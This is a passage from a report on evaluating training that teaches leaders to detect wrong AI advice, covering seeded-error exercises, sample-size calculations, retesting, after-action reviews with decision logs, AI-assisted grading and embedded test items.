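### Fairness and learned distrust

Trainees should know before the exercise that some of the advice will be wrong, and that errors will be more common than in real work. They shouldn't know the exact number of errors, or they will stop looking once they have found that many. The school can draw the number at random for each trainee, so that one manager gets three errors and another seven. Afterwards the instructor should show everyone which recommendations were wrong and what the clues were. People on a waiting list should get the course they were promised, unless it turned out to do harm.

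Seeded errors can teach leaders to distrust the system, which does more harm when the real system is rarely wrong. Suppose a course reduces the share of wrong recommendations that leaders accept by ten percentage points, and that accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the course prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations. It does more good than harm as long as the share of right recommendations that leaders reject rises by less than 2.5 points. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, the course prevents three mistakes per 1,000, and a rise of about 0.3 points would cancel the benefit. Even if accepting a wrong recommendation were five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a rise of about 1.5 points would cancel it.

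A course can therefore pass a test at the seeded error rate and still make trainees' decisions at work worse. Schools can tell trainees how often the real system fails and give them a final set of cases in which it fails about that often. Trainees who reject correct advice as often as before need more practice with a system that is usually right.

### How many leaders the test needs

Suppose untrained leaders accept 18% of wrong recommendations, and the school hopes that trained ones will accept only 8%. These were roughly the rates for the public and the cadets in the West Point study. The school wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of decisions in each group:

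n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.18 and p₂ = 0.08, n is about 173.4, so each group needs 174 decisions about wrong advice.

The figure of 174 decisions per group assumes that the decisions are independent. They aren't if each leader sees five wrong recommendations, because a leader who trusts the system too much will tend to accept several of them. Evaluators correct for this by multiplying the number of decisions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong recommendations per leader and r is the correlation between one leader's decisions. With five recommendations and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Each group then needs 174 × 1.8, or about 313 decisions, which means 63 leaders per group and 126 in all.

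| Wrong recommendations per leader | Leaders per group | Decisions per leader at a 20% error rate | Decisions per leader at a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 5 | 33 |
| 2 | 105 | 10 | 67 |
| 5 | 63 | 25 | 167 |
| 10 | 49 | 50 | 333 |
| 20 | 42 | 100 | 667 |

Making the exercise longer soon stops helping, because the school would need about 35 leaders per group even if each leader met an unlimited number of errors. Hemming and Taljaard make the same point about groups of people, where adding more groups increases statistical power more than making each group bigger.

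The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The school would need 35 leaders per group if it were zero and 91 if it were 0.4. Mishra and colleagues found almost no difference between people in overall accuracy, but this may hide differences in reliance, because someone who accepts all advice gains accuracy when the advice is right and loses as much when it is wrong. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using a pilot to estimate variation and dropout, but warn against using one to estimate how well the course works, because a small pilot can easily make the course look too good.

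The number of leaders needed depends more on the size of the hoped-for improvement than on the correlation. The cadets and the public differed in many ways besides training, so a short course may well achieve less than the ten-point difference between them. To detect a drop in accepted errors from 18% to 13%, the school would need 295 leaders per group. Education studies are rarely this large. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of studies in health professions education in which the median study had 25 participants, and only about one in five had enough participants to detect even a large effect.

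A school that wants to use relative self-reliance (RSR) needs even more cases. If leaders are right at first in 60% of the cases with wrong advice, five such cases give only three usable decisions.

If the members of a staff discuss a forecast and decide together, the school has to count that as one decision. With staffs of six, it needs 63 staffs per group, or 756 people across both groups. If leaders decide alone but the school assigns whole classes to each group, it needs more leaders because classmates' scores tend to be similar. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores, the number of leaders almost doubles, from 63 to about 122 per group, or seven classes.

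The same test is much worse at detecting learned distrust. Suppose leaders normally reject 5% of right advice. With 63 leaders per group, 20 right recommendations each and the same correlation of 0.2, the school can measure a change in that rate only to within about four percentage points. It could miss a rise large enough to cancel the training's benefit on a good system. To rule out such a rise, the school would have to follow leaders' decisions at work or pool results with other schools.

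### Running the exercise under time pressure

A manager who checks a forecast carefully when she has an hour may accept it without question when she has three minutes. The National Academies committee listed the effect of time pressure on decisions with AI as a question for research, so a school can't assume that leaders will use a skill in a crisis if they learned it with plenty of time. The school can test this by giving each leader the real job's time limit in a random half of the cases and more time in the rest. If training helps only when leaders have more time, the course has probably taught checks that take too long.

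The clock should start when the staff get the AI's output, because in real work the briefing takes up some of the leader's time. The school also has to decide in advance how to score a case when the leader runs out of time. In the flood case, a leader who doesn't decide leaves people in the building, so it makes sense to score that as a decision not to evacuate.

Leaders should get their cases in random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same cases. They shouldn't learn the right answers until the test is over. Feedback is useful in the course, but during the test it would teach the untrained group too. The people who score open-ended answers shouldn't know who has taken the course.

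### Retesting after some months and on a changed system

A test on the last day of a course shows what people can do while the lesson is fresh, so a retest after six months, with new cases of similar difficulty, is needed to show what they have kept. Trained and untrained leaders should both take the retest, because untrained leaders also learn from their work. The school should ask what AI systems they have used in the meantime, since someone who has had no AI advice for six months has had no chance to practise.

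Some leaders will have moved posts or be too busy to come back. If the school expects to lose 20%, it should start with 79 leaders per group to finish with 63. It should also compare the first test scores of those who return and those who don't, in case the weakest students stay away.

The AI system will probably also have changed by then. To find out whether the training still helps, the school can randomly give half of each group the old version and half the new one. If trained leaders do better than untrained ones only on the old version, the course has taught them that version's quirks, such as a weakness in narrow valleys that an update has fixed.

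The school can also make the system deteriorate during the exercise. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. People who experienced this fall chose a good move in 70% of the ten trials before it, 21% of the five trials after it and 33% of the last five, although the quality of the moves they chose before seeing the advice hardly changed. In the last five trials, only four of 48 people were back to at least 90% of their earlier performance. Few real systems would deteriorate this much, but the method shows both how far performance falls and how quickly people adapt. A course might improve only the speed of adaptation, and a single score for the whole exercise would hide this.

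### Signs that a test has gone wrong

| What went wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| The errors were too obvious | Untrained leaders catch nearly all of them |
| Nobody could have caught the errors | Experts with the same material miss them too |
| Leaders guessed how many errors there were | They stop questioning advice after finding that number |
| The course taught general suspicion | Leaders accept fewer wrong recommendations and fewer right ones |
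| The course taught general compliance | Accuracy rises, but leaders overrule wrong advice less often |
| The second set of cases was easier | Both groups' first judgments improve equally |
| Training spread to the comparison group | Untrained leaders start using checks taught only on the course |
| The software changed | It gives different advice on a fixed set of old cases |
| One case decided the result | The difference disappears when evaluators leave that case out |
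| There were too few decisions | The plausible range includes both no effect and a large one |

General compliance is the easiest of these to mistake for success. When Mishra and colleagues gave people more information about the AI's reasoning, the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people overruled wrong advice less often, 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. A school that reported only accuracy would miss that decline.

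A course can also appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious of AI in general. In an art-judging experiment that Liu reanalysed, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

A school can check whether cases are simply too hard by giving some leaders no AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* included such a group. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without its suggestions made fewer mistakes than people with them, so difficulty alone can't have caused all the errors.

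### What a school with 30 students can learn

A school with 30 students can put 15 in each group. If the course reduces the share of wrong recommendations that students accept from 18% to 8%, a test with five wrong recommendations per student has only about a 28% chance of detecting the improvement. Failing to detect one would therefore be weak evidence that the course doesn't work.

The school could still detect a very large improvement, such as a fall in accepted errors from 50% to about 22%. Even this estimate is slightly optimistic, because the formula is less accurate with small samples. Hemming and Taljaard recommend a correction when a trial has fewer than about 40 independent units (here, students).

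One class can also show how well its graduates perform, though not whether the course is the reason. If 30 trained students accept 18% of the wrong recommendations, the true rate for students like them is probably between 10% and 26%. From that range, a ministry can tell whether its officials accept most bad advice or only a little. The instructor can also learn from individual forecasts. If each of the 30 students sees five of ten wrong forecasts, about 15 students see each one. If 12 of them accept the same forecast, the instructor can ask them why.

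To measure the effect of a one-day course, the school can test a random half of the class in the morning, before the teaching starts, and the other half in the afternoon, after it ends. Everyone gets the course on the same day, and nobody takes the test twice. Students who have taken the test should not discuss the cases with those who haven't. Tiredness in the afternoon may make the course look slightly less effective than it is.

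If five classes of 30 do this with the same kinds of cases and the same error rate, they will have 150 students, more than the 126 required. Evaluators should compare the two halves within each class before combining the results, so that a strong class doesn't distort them. Five schools could finish in a year, while one school with one class a year would need five years, and its software would probably change several times. If students work in staffs of five, each class has only six staffs, so it would take 21 classes to reach 126 staffs.

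The schools should agree at the start how many classes to include. If they check the results after every class and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, they will be much more likely to approve a course that does nothing.

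## Feedback loops proposed for improving the training

A feedback loop measures decisions, uses the results to change something, and then measures again. Suppose the flood manager accepts a wrong forecast for a narrow valley and the school logs her decision. The model's developers could use the entry to correct the model, and her instructor could use it to show her what she missed. The school could combine it with everyone else's entries to judge whether its lesson on valleys works.

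Proposals often combine three aims that can conflict: improving the AI, improving the leader and evaluating the course. Developers want to fix a fault as soon as they find it, but a school that compares two classes needs the model to stay the same. A leader learns most if she sees the right answer immediately, but the school then can't test her on the same case.

### After-action reviews with a decision log

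An after-action review is a structured discussion held after an exercise. The US Army developed it in the 1970s. Before that, according to *Enhancing your practice*, a paper on debriefing in radiology, senior leaders lectured units on their performance, usually in a negative tone, which seemed to do more harm than good. In an after-action review, the leader instead asks open questions and the participants work out the answers. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* lists the four usual questions: what was supposed to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what people can learn.

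The evidence that such reviews help is fairly good. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples that compared performance with and without a debrief. The measures included simulator and game scores, personnel records, expert ratings and self-ratings. On average, debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations. The paper calls this a 25% improvement, which matches the change in percentile rank. An average performer would move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, but their score would not necessarily rise by 25%.

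Without three extreme results, the effect falls to 0.54. The effect was 0.58 in studies with objective measures and 1.07 in studies that relied on ratings, so some of the gain may be in how people feel about their performance. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, and only six of the 46 samples came from real work.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found a larger average effect of 0.79. But that average covers attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review* (Cradick, 2014) tested reviews with college discussion groups and found that they generally did not improve performance. None of these averages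 is specific to decisions made with AI advice, so a school has good reason to hold reviews but still has to measure how its trainees rely on that advice.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether a facilitator improves a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), though the gap narrowed when they excluded extreme results. In Keiser and Arthur's data, teams did better when they led their own reviews, and individuals did better with an expert. An instructor might therefore lead the review for a single manager and let an experienced staff run its own.

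The two analyses also differ on recordings. Video and similar aids made almost no difference in the earlier one, but in the later one, reviews were more effective when people had an objective record. A record seems especially useful for reviewing decisions made with AI advice, because a manager who has changed her mind may forget that she once disagreed with the model.

Several writers want to extend the review to AI. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. A training log would need only the records already used for scoring and a sentence giving the leader's reason. If the manager keeps a school open because "the model has newer readings than I do", but the gauge had stopped at noon, the instructor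 knows what to teach her, whereas a score would show only that she was wrong.

A log also saves time. The average debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data lasted about 18 minutes, which leaves 43 seconds for each of 25 decisions. The instructor can use the log to find the decisions where the leader and the AI disagreed, and spend the time on those.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reviewing how a person and an AI agent worked together. The two have 15 minutes to build a house in the video game Minecraft, and they have to cooperate because the agent can fetch materials but can't place blocks. Software logs what each does and films the game from both points of view. Afterwards the person can replay any moment and ask GPT-4, a language model, why the agent acted as it did. GPT-4 answers from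 the log and from notes on how the agent works.

The answers may be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately. A trainee who has just learned to question one AI system could then believe another system's false explanation of it, so the instructor should check the explanation against the log.

Showing people the AI's steps has limits too. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether an AI agent had completed its tasks correctly. Those who saw a diagram of the agent's steps understood its process better than those who saw only a chat. But in one task the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, and the diagram did little to help people notice this. For the same reason, a log of the gauges a flood model used won't show that one of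 them is broken, so somebody has to know about the fault.

### Student work that refines the AI

In *Building a New Brain*, Jensen (2025) proposes that military colleges record how students and teachers solve operational problems and use the best solutions to refine the military's AI models. Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, suggests using reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Developers would receive the data and use it to update the AI agents used across the force. Jensen reports no trial of the proposal.

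The loop could give models military knowledge they lack. But someone has to decide which solutions are best, and a class that shares a mistaken assumption would teach it to the model. If the students had worked with AI, some of their solutions would be the model's own suggestions, accepted without much thought. With a log of first judgments, developers could use the answers students gave before they saw any advice.

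A school can't use Jensen's loop to find out whether its teaching works. The loop could even make this harder to find out, because the model would change from class to class. If the exam cases went into the model's training data, the model would also answer them correctly in the exam, and students who accepted all its answers would score well.

### A person and an AI that adjust to each other

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that the person and the AI learn from each other continuously. The AI provides its reasons and confidence level, and the person corrects the AI and adds information it can't access. Their model has four parts: adjustable autonomy for the AI, several layers of oversight, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions with a confidence level from both the person and the AI.

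They express the model as equations. The AI's authority changes at the rate

k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is how far the person trusts the AI, S is how well the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is how uncertain the environment is. In their example T starts at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The rate is then 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to grow.

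The only trial is a computer simulation of an hour of planning for a strike on air defences in a coastal city. The planners must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. For the first 30 minutes, the simulated person and AI both improve. Then trust collapses and the AI loses its authority. The plan passes the proportionality test for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, abandon or redo it. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it behaves as doctrine expects. But they wrote the equations so that authority would fall when uncertainty rose, and the simulation mainly confirms that it does.

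Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues in which people used structured co-learning with a robot in a simulated search and rescue. It improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. If a leader trusts a system more than it deserves, the authority equation gives the system more authority, and the loop reinforces her over-reliance. A school also couldn't use this loop to judge its course, because the person and the AI change together.

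### Grading as a rehearsal for checking AI

Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, who is responsible for digital education at the US Army Command and General Staff College, proposes that teachers practise checking AI's work on students' essays before commanders have to check its work on targets. In *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he describes Athena, a grading assistant built by Army developers. Athena applies the grading rubric to an essay and recommends a grade, and the teacher decides the final grade.

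In a blind test, Athena graded 50 exams that teachers had already graded. Its grade was within five percentage points of the teacher's on 42 of them (84%), and the average difference was 2.6 points. Joyce calls this a powerful validation of its consistency. That depends on how widely the grades varied, which he doesn't report. If nearly all the essays had earned between 80% and 90%, a program that gave every student 85% would have done as well.

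The test also measured Athena, not the teachers. It recorded a human judgment and an AI judgment, two of the four records needed to score a decision. To get the other two, the college could have a panel agree on reference grades and let the teachers revise their own grades after seeing Athena's. The eight exams on which the teachers and Athena differed by more than five points would be the most useful, because a teacher who moves toward Athena's grade is either correcting a mistake or making one. Adding deliberate errors to Athena's grades, such as a high grade for a fluent essay that gets the doctrine wrong, would show whether teachers notice them.

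Joyce has also had Athena imitate 50 teachers, some strict and some lenient, on each of two language models, producing 100 grades per essay. He thinks disagreement among the grades teaches people to ask why the machines disagree, which is a good habit. But he goes too far when he also calls it a "quantification of uncertainty". If 95 of the 100 grades agree, that doesn't mean they have a 95% chance of being right, because the imitated teachers differ partly because they are set up to, and all 50 on one model can share its mistakes.

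Athena's work on exam instructions came close to a complete feedback loop. Students had complained in surveys that some of the instructions were confusing. Athena found contradictions between the instructions and the rubrics, and the faculty rewrote them for the following year. Joyce doesn't say whether the next class did better. The change improved the exams, which is useful but different from improving anyone's judgment of AI.

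Grading has advantages as practice because teachers do it hundreds of times and their mistakes are easy to correct and don't kill anyone. But teachers don't face time pressure comparable to a commander's, and skill at judging essays may not carry over to judging targets. Joyce, who co-founded an AI company in 2023, argues that the two tasks are parallel but has no evidence that the skill transfers.

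### Simulated task environments

Researchers have also proposed building standard games in which people work with AI. Such a game could record every action, give each group the same problem and keep the AI unchanged until the researchers chose to replace it. These features make such games the easiest setting in which to compare trained and untrained people.

Finding a suitable game has been difficult. Sonalysts, an American company that designs training, surveyed researchers and military experts, who asked for teams of six to 12 with roles that either people or AI agents could fill, and for automatic collection of many kinds of data. McCarthy and Asiala (2023), in *Defining a Research Testbed for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Research*, report that the company then reviewed 19 existing environments and scored ten of them in detail. None of the five best was suitable. Two could not include AI teammates,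 and the others had problems with teamwork, licensing or security. The company planned a new game about search and recovery in space, but hadn't yet established that it could afford to build it.

Asiala and McCarthy (2024), in *Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed*, chose questionnaires to go with that game, including a 20-item personality test. They think training doesn't change personality, so the scores could show whether two groups were alike at the start but not whether a course worked. Attitudes to a particular team can change with training, though a better attitude may not lead to better decisions.

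*Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI teammates to the military's large exercises, which mix real troops, people in simulators and simulated forces. In its example, analysts and a swarm of drones are hunting for a terrorist leader when a helicopter crashes, and both groups have to split up to search for survivors. The organisers would use the results to find gaps in skill and to revise how people and drones communicate. This exercise has not yet been run. The paper recommends using the actual AI software in such exercises, because a simplified imitation wouldn't show how it performs. It also warns that these exercises produce so much data that after-action reviews become difficult. A short decision log would be a sensible starting point for those reviews.

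### Test items in daily work

Leaders could get feedback without a training exercise, as airport security screeners do. Software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, she learns that it was a test and whether she caught it. She gets immediate feedback on a danger she might otherwise almost never see, and her employer can track her performance over time.

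An emergency agency could do the same with AI advice. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 forecasts a day and the software adds one planted error for every 50 real forecasts. She would see two planted errors a week, or about 100 a year, compared with five in a typical exercise. The agency could also use them to check, months later, whether a course had changed what people do at work, which Kirkpatrick calls behaviour. If it sent a random half of its analysts on the course first, it could compare how the two halves handled the same planted errors.

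The method is practical at airports because screeners make many similar decisions and the software reveals the fictional weapon before anyone acts on it. At the same rate, a minister who uses AI advice twice a month would see one planted error every two years. A false forecast in a real emergency could also send ambulances to the wrong district, so the agency would have to limit the tests to routine periods and reveal each one before any order went out. Analysts might also start to dismiss real anomalies as tests. There appears to be no published trial of the method with leaders who use AI advice.

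### Which loops can evaluate a course

| Loop | What changes as a result | Tried so far | Could it evaluate a course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review with a decision log | The leader, and the lesson if the school pools the logs | Reviews often, tools that explain an AI's actions only recently | Yes, with a comparison group and fixed software |
| Student solutions refine the AI (Jensen) | The AI | No | No |
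| Person and AI adjust to each other (Maathuis and Cools) | Both | In simulation | No, because both change at once |
| AI-assisted grading (Joyce) | The teacher's skill and the exam | Yes, but without a test of the teachers | Only with reference grades and seeded errors |
| Simulated task environment | The team, the AI or the training | As research tools | Yes, for the tasks it contains |
| Test items in daily work | The leader | At airports | Yes, if some staff have not yet taken the course |

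The feedback loops that can evaluate a course all keep the AI's advice the same for trained and untrained people. A school can still send its logs to the AI's developers, as long as it keeps the version it uses for testing unchanged.

### One full cycle for a staff course

Suppose a staff course for emergency managers has 30 students in spring. In the final exercise, each student makes 25 decisions about buildings with advice from a flood model, and the advice is wrong in five of them. The software locks each first judgment before it shows the advice, then asks for a final decision and a one-sentence reason. The students are right at first in 100 of the 150 cases where the model is wrong, and they keep the right answer in 60 of those 100, so their RSR is 60%.

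The same evening, the instructor sorts the 40 lost answers by type of error. In 28, the forecast relied on a gauge that had stopped updating. For 19 of those 28, the students wrote that the model had more recent data than they did. They had assumed its data were current. They were not deferring to AI in general, since they resisted 80% of its other errors.

The next day the instructor shows the students which forecasts were wrong and how the students could have known. Then the school replaces 40 minutes of its lecture on automation bias with a drill. Students see eight forecasts, half of them based on stale readings, and must find the time of the last reading before they decide. They learn the right answer after each forecast.

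In autumn another 30 students arrive. Half, chosen at random, get the old lecture and the other half get the drill. Both groups take an exercise with new buildings, the same kinds of error and the same version of the model.

| | Spring, old lecture | Autumn, old lecture | Autumn, drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept despite a stale gauge | 12 of 40 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
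| Right answers kept despite other errors | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| RSR | 60% | 62% | 76% |
| RAIR | 126 of 180 (70%) | 62 of 90 (69%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 81% | 82% |

Students who did the drill kept twice as many right answers when the gauge was stale, and they accepted useful corrections about as often as the others. The autumn students who heard the old lecture did about as well as the spring class, so the autumn students were probably not just better. Final accuracy hardly changed, because stale gauges mattered in only 20 of each half's 375 decisions, so a school that looked only at accuracy would have dropped the drill despite its benefit.

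These numbers are invented, but real results like them wouldn't be conclusive. If the drill did nothing, a gap as large as 7 against 14 out of 20 would still appear about 6% of the time. The school should divide the next class in the same way. If that class gave the same result, chance alone would produce a combined gap that large less than 1% of the time.

Meanwhile, the school sends the stale-gauge cases to the model's developers, who add a warning that appears when a reading is old. The following year, the school gives half the class the saved advice and the other half the new version. If students with the new version catch the stale gauges without the drill, the school can drop the drill and use the 40 minutes for the next most common error.

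### How the loops go wrong

Students pass test cases on to the next class, or notice that the planted errors always involve a gauge, so scores rise while judgment stays the same. The school can check for this by mixing old and new cases. If students resist 80% of the errors in old cases but 55% in new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably learned the cases. To fix this, the school can keep a large pool of cases, retire some regularly, and include at least one kind of error that no earlier class has met.

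Reviews can also reward bad decisions that turn out well by luck. Suppose managers accept 40 unsound forecasts that buildings will stay dry, but the river drops and only ten of the buildings flood. A board that investigates failures, as Mackiewicz proposes, would see those ten cases and miss 30 equally bad decisions. His after-action reports would help if they covered successes as thoroughly as failures, and if reviewers read the leader's reason for each decision before learning the outcome.

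Feedback often comes too late to be useful. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond the Grade* describes teachers at the Army's staff college who have so many essays to mark that their comments become late, brief and generic. The article, written by three people who work at the college, favours a tool that drafts comments for the teacher to edit. It reports "measurable gains" in quality and timeliness but gives no figures, and one of the three directs the department behind the tool. A teacher with hundreds of essays may also approve the drafts without reading them closely, which would be another case of over-reliance. In an exercise with fixed reference answers, the simplest way to avoid late feedback is to reveal the answers the same day.

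Leaders may hide their overrides if the log can hurt their careers. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that people who expect punishment become defensive and share less, and that raters become less accurate when a personnel decision depends on their rating. Their definition of a debrief excludes appraisals used for personnel decisions. A firefighter quoted in *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* valued after-action reviews for the chance "to say something without retribution".

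A leader can hide an override by looking at the advice first and entering it as her own judgment, so that the log shows no disagreement. First judgments then start to match the AI's advice suspiciously often. In the earlier example, the manager's first judgment matched the model's advice in 66 of 100 decisions. If a class of similar students matches it in 95 of 100, many of them are probably copying. Training software can prevent most of this by locking the first judgment before it shows the advice. The school can also give named results only to the student and her instructor, and report totals to everyone else.

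That promise is harder to make outside the classroom. After a real strike or a failed evacuation, investigators need to know who decided what. An agency should therefore keep its training logs apart from its operational records and tell people which of the two they are filling in.

Finally, an update to the AI can make results from different classes impossible to compare. A school can't count on going back to the old version, because the vendor may withdraw it, and this is one more reason to save the AI's advice itself. One of the two language models on which Joyce ran Athena had been retired by the time his article appeared.
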